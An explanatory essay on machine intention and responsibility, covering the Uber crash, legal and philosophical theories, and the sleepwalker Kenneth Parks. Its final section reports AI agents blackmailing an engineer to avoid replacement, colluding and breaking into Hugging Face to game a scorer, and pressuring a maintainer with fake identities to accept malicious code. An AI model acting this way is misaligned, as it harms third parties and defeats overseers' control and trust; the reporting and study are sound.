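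Uber's software calculated that the necessary braking exceeded a limit and started the delay. It did not weigh false alarms against real emergencies, which the engineers had already done when they wrote the rule.

The software's final label was "bicycle", a category the NTSB calls "bicyclist" in places. According to the NTSB, the software used the label to help predict a path, and the emergency rule depended on how hard the car would have to brake. Bicycles in traffic usually have people on them, but nothing in that account suggests that the software represented a bicycle as carrying someone who could be hurt. The engineers who named the label connected it with people, as the programmers who named the "danger" score did with that score.

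Even if the car had classified Herzberg correctly, it probably would not have chosen to hit a person. After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block and kept an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This version would have saved her life, but "pedestrian" could still have been only a label for things that move in a certain way. A car can avoid people reliably without any representation of what being hit does to them.

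The car selected a path, and then a delay before braking, under rules that treated Herzberg as an object with a position and a speed. It therefore did not choose to hit her as a person, either by driving on or by braking too late.

### Measuring intention from the outside

Investigators will not always have such a clear account of how a machine works. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to look for evidence of intention in a machine's behavior. They are concerned with accountability and think it plausible that manufacturers should face a higher standard if their machines harm people intentionally than if the harm is negligent or accidental.

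The formal definitions applied to the reversed robot compared how much it valued different outcomes. This method instead compares probabilities. It requires a model of the situation, including the moves open to the car and the chances of what follows. For any moment before a crash, let *P*(low) and *P*(high) be the lowest and highest chances of a collision that any reasonable way of driving could achieve from there. Let *P*(car) be the chance given how this car drives. The method then calculates two numbers:

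scope of agency = *P*(high) − *P*(low)

intention quotient = (*P*(car) − *P*(low)) / (*P*(high) − *P*(low))

The scope of agency, called "agency" in *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), measures how much difference the driving could make to the chance of a collision. The intention quotient measures where the car falls within that range. It is 0 if the car does as much as possible to avoid a collision, and 1 if it does as much as possible to cause one. The comparison leaves out unreasonable ways of driving, such as stopping when nobody is near, since otherwise the car would be compared with one that never moved.

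Suppose a car with software like Uber's approaches a woman who is crossing mid-block. The numbers below are invented.

| Moment | *P*(low) | *P*(car) | *P*(high) | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds before | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| One second before | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

To combine the two moments, we weight each quotient by its scope, so that a moment when the car could do little counts for little:

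(0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80

The average scope is 0.50. In their experiments, when the scope is at least 0.5, Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. By these thresholds, our car's behaviour is evidence that it intended the collision.

Their test case was a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, so they reached no verdict. They then varied how slippery the road was and how careful the pedestrian was, and removed the truck in some versions. With 20 variations added to the original scenario, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, which they counted as evidence of intention.

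They also put two other simulated drivers in the same scenario. One ended with a quotient of 0.14, which was evidence against intention. The other was still at 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so the result was inconclusive. They could hardly have distinguished the three drivers using the original collision alone, which is a good reason to look at variations.

A high quotient shows that a car drove much as it would have if it had been aiming at a collision, but not that it was aiming at one. The car in the invented example drove on because its software predicted that a bicycle would stay in its lane. An investigator might discover this by adding a crosswalk to the scenario and finding that the car now stopped, but would have to think of trying that. Cano Córdoba and colleagues did not vary the location of the crosswalk.

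Even a perfect set of variations could not show that a car understood what it was doing. If we replaced the woman with a crash-test dummy that looked and moved exactly as she did, every probability would stay the same, and so would the quotient. If hitting an object at a certain spot always means killing a woman, the two outcomes also have the same quotient. We cannot tell from the quotient which of them the car was aiming at, or whether it represented either. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their method cannot access the agent's beliefs, so they claim only that it gives incomplete evidence of intention.

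### Levels of criminal intent

Criminal courts also have to infer what someone had in mind from what she did, but they do not treat intention as all or nothing. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, distinguishes four levels of fault:

- *Purpose.* Causing the result is the person's conscious aim, as it is for the man who poisons his rival.
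- *Knowledge.* The person is practically certain that the result will follow, as the tactical bomber may be about the civilians near his target.
- *Recklessness.* The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregards it.
- *Negligence.* The person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it, and the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care.

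Uber's car did not intend Herzberg's death, had no knowledge of it, and did not consciously disregard the risk to her. Negligence does not fit the car either, although people can be negligent without thinking of their victim at all. Negligence is a failure to notice what a reasonable person would have noticed, and the law applies this standard to people because they can try to meet it. The car could not have taken more care than its design allowed, but its designers and operator could have taken more care.

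In March 2019, the prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so even this lesser offence depends on her state of mind. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash and sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020.

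### Ayres and Balkin on risky agents

The law had little need to consider the machine's state of mind in the Tempe case, because an employee was at the wheel. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin consider what should happen when a program does the work an employee would have done. The title of their 2024 essay states their proposal: *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*.

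Ayres and Balkin start from the fact that liability often depends on intent. If programs have no intentions, a company might escape liability by using a program to do what would be unlawful for a person to do intentionally. They want to prevent this with objective standards. A court can ascribe an intention to a program based on how it behaves, whatever is going on inside it, or ask whether the people who built or used the program took enough care. They think nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they have replaced a human agent with an artificial one.

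The example of a taxi firm shows why this is attractive. If one of its drivers carelessly runs someone over while working, the firm normally has to pay, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It would be odd if the firm could avoid paying by replacing the driver with software that drove just as badly.

In a case like Herzberg's, a court following this approach could ask whether a careful company would have tested a car with these limitations on a city street with one poorly supervised operator. It would not have to decide whether the car had a mind. The NTSB's findings suggest that a careful company would not have run the test this way, although US law bars courts from using NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

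Under the proposal, a court that ascribed a legal "intention" to a program would be deciding how to allocate liability, much as it does when it treats a company as a person. It would not be finding that the program chose anything. An objective standard is also easier to justify when the result is damages than when it is a prison sentence, since many people think that nobody should go to prison without a guilty mind.

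### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that in some cases nobody will be to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning can change its behaviour in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that nobody can justly be held responsible for what such a machine does, and called this a responsibility gap.

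Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could behave unexpectedly, and the officer who sent it did not order this attack. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought someone must be responsible for killing in war, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

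The usual reply is that the designers and operators are responsible. If they cannot predict how a machine will behave, they know that, and they can test it further or not release it. Similarly, a man who lets a strange dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though he could not know which child it would bite.

The Tempe crash supports this reply. Nobody had to predict the exact sequence of labels to see that the software might misclassify someone crossing the road. The other important failures, such as the missing provision for jaywalkers and the one-second delay, were in rules people had written. Many people could be held responsible, though the criminal courts convicted only the operator.

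The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger if everyone has been careful. Suppose a company tests a car thoroughly, keeps every safety system on and employs two attentive operators, but a failure that nobody could reasonably have found kills a pedestrian. The designers knew that some failure was possible, but anyone who builds a bridge knows that too, so it may be unfair to blame the designers.

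But the lack of anyone to blame is a gap only if someone should be blamed. When a well-maintained bridge collapses in an earthquake that no engineer expected, we call it an accident, and the victims may still receive compensation. The pedestrian's death would seem different if the car had chosen to kill, because a choice to kill normally deserves blame. If the car only selected a path, the death may also have been an accident.

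A more practical worry is that many people may each contribute a little to the harm. One engineer writes the rule that discards an object's history, another adds the delay, and a manager removes the second operator. Each may have expected the others' safeguards to work. The company can still be liable for the combined result, but it may be hard to find one person whose actions were bad enough to deserve punishment.

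### Proposals from 2026

Two papers from 2026 address what might happen as machines act for longer with less supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, warn of an "attribution failure", in which a system's developers may lack the mental state the law requires, its users may be too far removed from its decisions, and the system itself cannot have legal duties.

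They propose to measure how far a system behaves *as if* it had intentions, so that people can supervise it accordingly. Evaluators would give it a score from 0 to 4 for each of five features:

- *Purpose*, or having a stable objective.
- *Foresight*, or anticipating later consequences.
- *Volition*, or starting actions without a prompt.
- *Temporal commitment*, or keeping to a plan over time and despite interruptions.
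- *Coherence*, or using means that consistently fit its ends.

The average places a system in one of five levels. Chiappetta and Mahari describe an imaginary system that drafts contracts and suggests negotiating positions. They give it an average of about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest level, and suggest requiring a lawyer to approve its most important clauses. Developers could also lower a system's score by limiting its memory or its freedom to start new tasks.

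An average can hide a low score for foresight, the feature that matters most for harm. A system that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 16 / 5 = 3.2, which is higher than the contract system's score, despite anticipating no consequences. Evaluators would therefore need to check the foresight score separately, and then find out whether the consequences the system anticipated included injuries to people. Chiappetta and Mahari do not claim that their test detects consciousness or moral agency, and they say it still needs validation.

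Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, address the more basic problem of finding out which system caused the harm. They imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve her home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because her network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the programs no longer exist, and no company accepts that its program approved the connection.

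Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out the system itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They quote Balkin's earlier view that the key legal question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings". They think allocating these among humans will not be enough once AI systems pursue their own goals with little supervision, because the law will then need to influence the systems directly.

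Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a kind of company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. A digital certificate would connect each official action to the company, and so to its owners. Because the systems running it would need its money and computing power for their own goals, they would have a reason to avoid fines. Arbel and colleagues stress that this would work whether or not the systems were conscious.

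Neither kind of identity would have changed much in Tempe. Everyone knew which car had hit Herzberg, who owned it and who was sitting in it. Uber could have paid a fine and taken the threat of one into account, but fining the car's software would have been pointless, because it had no money and the threat could not have affected how it planned its route.

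## A man who killed while sleepwalking

Reben's arm, the kitchen robot and Uber's car were not aware of what they were doing to people, but they lacked so much else that it is hard to tell how much this lack of awareness mattered. A better test would be a person who temporarily lost only that awareness. Kenneth Parks may have been such a person. In 1987 he killed his mother-in-law, and a Canadian jury acquitted him after hearing evidence that he was asleep.

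### From the couch to the police station

Marlys Edwardh (2004), one of Parks's lawyers, describes the night in *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism*. Parks, who was 23, fell asleep on his living-room couch between 1 and 2 a.m. on 24 May. Several hours later he got up, put on his shoes and jacket, and went out, leaving the front door open, which he normally never did. He drove 23 kilometres, mostly on a highway, to the home of his wife's parents, Barbara Ann and Denis Woods. Levy and Bayne (2004), in *Doing without deliberation*, add that he let himself in with a key, strangled his father-in-law unconscious, and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He then drove to a nearby police station and said he had just killed two people, although Denis Woods survived.

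Parks had no obvious motive. He had gambled on horse races, stolen some $30,000 from his employer and lost his job. But his parents-in-law had stood by him, and Barbara Ann Woods used to call him the "gentle giant". He was due at their house for supper that same day to discuss his problems.

The jury acquitted him of murder, and the judge acquitted him of attempted murder. The prosecution appealed and lost, then appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada, which upheld the acquittal in *R. v. Parks* (1992).

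### The sleep evidence and the law of automatism

Five doctors testified for the defence, and all of them thought Parks had been sleepwalking. They told the jury that:

- Several members of his family had sleepwalked, talked in their sleep or had other sleep problems.
- About 2 to 2.5% of normal adults have sleepwalked at least once, and it is not an illness.
- A sleepwalker cannot carry out a plan that he made while awake, and cannot understand or stop what he is doing.
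- In deep sleep the cortex, which controls thought and voluntary movement, is "effectively in coma", while older parts of the brain can still move the body around and respond to its surroundings.

Violence by sleepwalkers is rare. One of the doctors, a sleep specialist, had come across only five or six aggressive sleepwalkers in his career. The prosecution had its own experts in the courtroom but did not call them to testify.

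Lawyers call behaviour like this *automatism*. The Supreme Court of Canada quoted an English judge's account, which covers both a spasm, where the muscles move without any control by the mind, and an act by someone who is not conscious of what he is doing. The court treated automatism, which people call a defence, as part of a more basic rule that nobody is guilty of a crime unless he acted voluntarily. Once the accused has produced some evidence of automatism, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the act was voluntary. To acquit Parks, the jury therefore only had to think that he might have been asleep.

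By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that Parks had been sleepwalking. The judges had to decide whether sleepwalking was a "disease of the mind", a legal category that would have led to a verdict of insanity and probably to detention in hospital. In earlier cases, judges had asked whether the cause lay inside the person or outside, as with a blow to the head, and whether the danger was likely to recur. Justice La Forest found the first question unhelpful, because stress and lack of sleep might affect a sleeping person much as a concussion affects someone who is awake. The evidence on the second question was that Parks was extremely unlikely to be violent in his sleep again. There was no other reason to find him insane, so the Court upheld the acquittal.

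The court said that different medical evidence might lead to a different result. A year earlier, an English court had treated sleepwalking as a disease of the mind in the case of a man who hit a sleeping friend over the head with a video recorder. Canadian law has since become stricter. Healy's *Automatism Confined* explains that after *R. v. Stone* (1999) a court starts by presuming that automatism comes from a mental disorder, and the accused must rebut that presumption.

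### Was he really asleep?

Some lawyers found the result hard to accept. Grant and Spitz (1993), in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism*, point out that Parks drove to one particular house and attacked the people who lived there. They ask what directed the drive if his mind did not. They also call the prosecution's case "woefully inadequate", which left the judges with almost no evidence against his defence.

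The destination is weaker evidence against sleepwalking than it looks, because someone acting out of habit would also end up somewhere familiar. According to Edwardh, the trip usually took Parks ten to fifteen minutes, so he knew the route. The attack is harder to explain by habit, because he had no history of violence.

*While You Were Sleepwalking*, a review of sleep disorders and the law, considers whether Parks was sleepwalking or had REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams. It finds sleepwalking more likely, partly because the episode lasted so long and Parks could not recall even a fragment of a dream. It says he had no memory of the events, but Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy’s Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, describes his memory as fragmented. If Parks did remember fragments, he may have been dimly aware of some of what he was doing.

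### Complex behaviour without awareness

If the doctors were right, Parks was asleep when he drove to the right house, unlocked it and overpowered a grown man. The kitchen robot drove around a chair to reach a spoon, which showed that it had a goal. Parks adjusted his movements to far more complicated surroundings and to people who presumably resisted. Yet the law did not count what he did as voluntary.

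An observer who judged Parks only by the complexity of his behaviour would have concluded that he was choosing what to do. The same mistake is possible in a less terrible case that Caruso retells. A woman who had taken a sleeping pill got out of bed, logged on to her computer and sent three emails in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day. She remembered none of it. So even quite flexible behaviour does not show whether someone chose to act.

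One could reply that the sleepwalker does choose, but badly. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* says that sleepwalkers act mostly automatically but also make "primitive decisions", the kind a mind can make when it cannot consider consequences any further. It cites a brain scan of a sleepwalker in which large areas of the frontal and parietal cortex were inactive while some deeper regions were active. Its view contradicts the doctors at the trial, who said that sleepwalkers have no will at all.

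But even if Parks made a primitive decision, it need not have been a decision to kill his mother-in-law. He might have decided to push away something that was grabbing him, or to strike at a shape in the dark. He would then have chosen a movement without choosing the harm, much as a machine can choose to lower an arm without choosing to hurt Ann. Unlike the machine, Parks had known for years what a knife does to a person, but he lacked access to that knowledge that night.

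### Levy on awareness and blame

The philosopher Neil Levy builds an account of responsibility on cases like this in his 2014 book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, which Caruso summarises. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly blame someone for an act only if it expresses her own attitudes and she could have adjusted it in response to reasons.
2. For this to be so, the facts that make the act bad have to be available to the whole range of her beliefs, aims and values.
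3. Only awareness makes facts available in this way.
4. Therefore we can fairly blame someone for a bad act only if she was aware of at least some of the facts that made it bad.

Levy means the facts as the person sees them. If a woman stirs sugar into her rival's tea thinking it is arsenic, she is aware of what makes her act bad.

The third premise rests on global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of them at once. Without the broadcast, a local network can still run what Levy calls an action script. For example, learner drivers have to think about each step of changing gear, but with practice each movement triggers the next. Once triggered, a script like this runs to its end and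 is little affected by anything new.

On this account, seeing Barbara Ann Woods helped guide Parks's hand but did not engage his affection for her or his belief that killing is wrong. Levy regards the behaviour as complex but not really flexible, since her cries did not stop him. Scripts explain his driving better than the stabbing, because he had often practised driving but presumably never stabbing anyone. Levy could say that the script consisted of simpler movements, such as gripping and striking, but he would still have to explain why they combined into an attack.

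The finger-pricking arm fails Levy's test more thoroughly than the sleepwalker does. Its sensor reading goes to the program that runs the motor, and the machine has no values for the reading to reach.

Levy uses "awareness" to mean access to information rather than experience. He says that philosophers' zombies "lack nothing in the way of awareness", even if there is nothing it is like to be one. A machine might therefore have the awareness he requires without feeling anything. *Artificial consciousness* describes a proposed AI system based on the same theory of the brain. Separate processes would analyse a moral problem, for example by considering consequences, duties or past experience. They would then compete for a shared workspace, and the winner would send its result to all the others. This design might broadcast information as the theory describes, but Levy treats awareness as only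 a necessary condition for responsibility. He has argued elsewhere that luck prevents even human beings from ever being truly responsible for what they do.

### Lapses and habits

Several philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly, Angela Smith and George Sher, deny that blame requires this kind of awareness. Smith discusses someone who forgets a close friend's birthday. He wasn't aware of neglecting her, but she may reasonably feel hurt, because forgetting can reveal how little he cares. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, take a middle position, accepting that awareness is relevant to responsibility, since it seems worse to harm someone knowingly than unknowingly, but denying that it is necessary.

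Levy answers in *The importance of awareness* (2013) that a person's values are the attitudes she is conscious of, and that only acts she chooses by conscious deliberation express what she values. This seems too strict for the forgotten birthday. A man might sincerely believe that he values his friend and still show by years of forgetting that he doesn't. Levy's view is more convincing for a single lapse, which may show only that the man was tired.

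The Parks case does not show which side is right, because both can excuse him, though for different reasons. A philosopher who blames people for what their unconscious acts reveal can excuse Parks because, by all accounts, his attack revealed no hostility towards his parents-in-law.

Habits are a more useful comparison, because people act on them with little awareness and we often hold them responsible. Levy and Bayne imagine a man who sees someone drop a fifty-dollar bill and pockets it before he has had time to think. He seems blameworthy, and Parks does not. Levy and Bayne consider three explanations:

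- *Deliberation.* Neither man deliberated, so this does not separate them. It would also deny credit to a driver who swerves into an embankment to avoid a child, although he had no time to deliberate.
- *Character.* The killing was out of character for Parks. But if a man with a history of violence killed someone while sleepwalking, we would still excuse him.
- *Control.* Parks seems to have had less control over what he did. That the attack was out of character may count mainly as evidence of this.

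Levy and Bayne find control the most promising explanation, although they warn that it does not draw a sharp line. The control has to be the person's, because even a sleepwalker's brain controls his balance. A person with this kind of control can respond to an interruption. The man picking up the money would probably have handed it back if its owner had turned round, but a sleepwalker following a script that does not respond to his victim's cries could not be stopped that way. Reben's arm also lacks this kind of control, since it would finish its movement whatever Ann said.

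### Himma on experience

Kenneth Himma thinks that access is not enough. In a 2009 paper on artificial agency, he argues that everything a moral agent needs, including free choice and the ability to deliberate about right and wrong, presupposes inner experience such as the feeling of pain. One of his arguments concerns what it means to hold someone to account:

1. A moral agent is something that others can properly hold to account for what it does.
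2. To hold something to account is to make it liable to praise and blame, or reward and punishment.
3. These responses make sense only for a being that can feel something, such as pride, shame or discomfort.
4. Therefore only a being with experience can be a moral agent.

This argument works for the arm, which presumably feels nothing, but it does not explain why Parks should go free. He was awake at his trial and would have felt a prison sentence. Himma can say that Parks is a moral agent who did not exercise his agency that night, but to explain why, he would need something like Levy's point about awareness or control.

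The third premise is also questionable. We blame people partly so that they will see what they did wrong and change, and we might have a reason to reproach a system that could understand a reproach and act on it, even if it felt nothing. Himma's argument is stronger for punishment, which is supposed to be unpleasant. But the argument doesn't directly show that *choosing* requires experience, because something could choose and still be impossible to punish. To show that, Himma relies on his further claim that free choice itself presupposes experience, which a defender of access denies.

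### Floridi and Sanders on mindless morality

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders go to the opposite extreme. In their 2004 paper "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", they defend what they call a "mind-less morality", in which a system can be a source of good or evil without any mental states. They argue that:

1. Something is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so.
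2. An agent is a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil.
3. Neither condition mentions mental states.
4. Therefore something without a mind can be a moral agent.

They call such an agent "accountable", meaning only that it is the source of the good or evil. They reserve "responsible" for those who deserve praise or blame, and do not claim that mindless agents deserve either. They suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting a harmful program instead of punishing it.

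By their definition, Parks was a source of evil that night whether or not he was aware of anything. Chief Justice Lamer took a similar attitude to him. He agreed that Parks should go free, but wanted the trial judge to consider imposing conditions, such as regular reports to a sleep specialist. Lamer observed that the risk of Parks killing someone in his sleep had been tiny before 1987 too, yet it had happened. Most of his colleagues refused, partly because they thought a court should not restrict an acquitted man's liberty over such a remote possibility. People have a claim to liberty that programs do not, so disconnecting a program needs much less justification.

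Reben's arm may not be a moral agent even in this undemanding sense. It reacts to a finger, and a program like the one with the secret seed changes its stored number every time, but the rule for changing it stays the same. Floridi and Sanders add that the answer depends on the level at which we describe the system. A program may seem to adapt when we watch it from outside, but reading its code may show that it follows fixed rules.

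Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent without requiring it to have a mind. Their definition is useful to someone who has to stop a harmful system, because she doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree about minds. But calling the system a moral agent in this sense leaves open whether it chose to do harm.

### Must a chooser be aware of itself?

Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015), in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, require more than awareness of the facts. They start from research on what people ordinarily count as a free choice:

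1. A choice is free only if the action is intentional.
2. An action is intentional only if the agent is aware of doing it while doing it.
3. This means being aware of it as something that *I* am doing.
4. Therefore free choice requires self-consciousness.

They illustrate the third premise with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He knew all along that someone was making a mess, but he had no reason to check his own cart until he realised "I am making a mess".

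They also built a simulated robot to show what such a thought might do. A hacker's virus makes the robot assault an injured man whenever it intends to help him. The first version assumes that anyone who acts knowing the effects must have intended the action. It therefore concludes that it intended to harm the man as well as to help him, which is a contradiction. The second version checks whether its movements match an intention it attributes to itself. When it finds that it is attacking without having intended to, it shuts itself down.

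If the doctors were right, Parks had no such check, because he did not have the thought "I am stabbing my mother-in-law". The arm has none either, because nothing in it represents the arm as itself. But the simulated robot does its check with logical rules, and we don't need to suppose that it feels anything, so self-consciousness in this sense is another kind of access.

The check also gives people only limited protection, because it compares actions with intentions without testing whether the intentions are good. If the hacker had changed the intention itself, so that the robot meant to assault the man, the assault would presumably have passed the check.

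Bello and colleagues' requirement seems too strict for choosing in general. O'Brien's cat may well choose to stop stalking its pigeon, though it probably has no thought about itself. The requirement is more plausible for the kind of choice that makes someone answerable, because a person can hardly hold herself back from an act she does not recognise as her own.

### Waking Parks up

Parks acted without awareness and did not choose to kill. The arm also acts without awareness and does not choose to hurt anyone, but there is a large difference between them. Sleep suspended capacities that Parks normally had and the arm lacks. When awake, he could recognise his mother-in-law, knew what a knife would do to her, and cared about her. Waking him in the car would have been enough to let him turn around.

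The arm would go on pricking fingers exactly as before even if an engineer gave it a workspace of the kind Levy describes. The signal "finger present" would then go to every part of the controller at once: the motor routine, the routine that computes the next number and perhaps a counter that records how many people the arm has pricked. None of these contains any information about people or any preference about what happens to them.

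## Language-model agents that can describe harm

A current chatbot can describe the puncture, the pain and the small risk of infection that would result if a needle came down on Ann's finger. It can add that the prick would matter more if she were a violinist with a concert that evening. Reben's arm and Uber's car had no such information.

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to be helpful and to avoid causing harm. A language model becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to tools, such as email or a web browser, and gives it a task that takes many steps. In 2025, agents blackmailed people in simulations, and in July 2026 others acted against real people and companies. Someone who denies that these agents chose to do harm can't argue that the agents had no information about people.

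### The blackmail tests of 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a set of tests called "Agentic Misalignment" in June 2025. In the fictional scenario Willison describes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, and many threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", many models let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

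In the blackmail scenario, the threat to the engineer was a means to an end. A blackmailer who gets what he wants has no need to reveal the secret, but the threat could work only because exposure would be bad for the engineer. If the emails had revealed instead that he played chess on Thursdays, a model that threatened to tell his wife would have had no grasp of what hurts people. The models threatened to reveal his affair, so something in them must have distinguished a damaging secret from a harmless one. In the version with the emergency alert, the executive's death was itself the means of preventing the replacement.

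In examples that Anthropic published, the models also wrote that blackmail was unethical and then argued that the threat of replacement justified it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

### Why later Claude models stopped

Anthropic's explanation makes the blackmail look more like Claude continuing a story than carrying out a plan. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say that the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. In their account, when Claude faced an unfamiliar situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it with the kind of AI character it knew from its training text, which includes a good deal of science fiction.

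They have some evidence for this. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems also made it behave better, even though the stories were not about blackmail. When Kutasov and colleagues combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

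The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each of several kinds of extra training, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
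| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because the model's own conduct improved even though it had practised only giving advice. The model may have used the same concept of wrongdoing to advise others and to decide what to do itself, or the training may just have given it a nicer character to play.

heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this is weak evidence of good character because Anthropic had trained both on situations much like the test. It did not train later models that way. But other problems remain, and a 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's research blog describes agents that altered records and hid a code change in simulated workplaces.

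A model that learned blackmail from stories might still intend to blackmail someone. A boy who learns from films how to blackmail people, and then tries it on a teacher, is a blackmailer. An actor who plays a blackmailer isn't one, because he knows that nobody is in danger and would stop if the other actor were really frightened. The figures for Claude Opus 4 suggest that it was not much like the actor, because it blackmailed the engineer far more often when it wrote that he was real. But the figures are not conclusive. Anthropic did not control which statement the model made in each run, and a model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects someone to check.

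### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent had to attack a practice program through a specific weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed some of its private data.

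Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had worked out how to produce the proof without completing the task, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject the proof. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers.

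The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and any agent could have passed by handing in the proof. Hundreds of them spent days on varied and ingenious work that makes sense only if they believed something false. This is good evidence that they had representations, for the same reason that the kitchen robot's attempts to pick up a painted spoon are evidence that it had them.

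The agents used the break-in as a means of getting information, but they did not need to damage the company. If they had found the same information on a server that belonged to nobody, they would have had everything they wanted. In this respect they resemble the tactical bomber, or a student who breaks into a school office to find out how the teachers mark exams but doesn't want to upset the secretary. The student knows that he shouldn't be there, and METR reports that the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat and because they tended to help their "peers".

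However, someone can recognise that an act is unethical without thinking about its victims. A clerk, for example, may know that he mustn't copy a certain file without ever considering whom the rule protects. METR's findings are stronger evidence that the agents represented the break-in as wrong than that they represented it as harming particular people.

Unlike the kitchen robot with a scream detector, the agents could also weigh one thing against another. One of them considered an experiment on the scorer, put the risk to its own task at more than 10% and the chance of any benefit at under 5%, and gave up the idea. Others sacrificed their own chance of passing to get information for the group. In these cases they weighed their own success against the group's, but did not weigh either against the interests of Hugging Face. At least one agent refused to join the attack on the ground that it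 was malicious. This suggests that an agent could use information about the wrongness of the attack to decide what to do, even though it made no difference to most of them.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

Later that month, an agent tried to manipulate a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was running a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. It had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

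In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

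Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the nine runs aren't independent.

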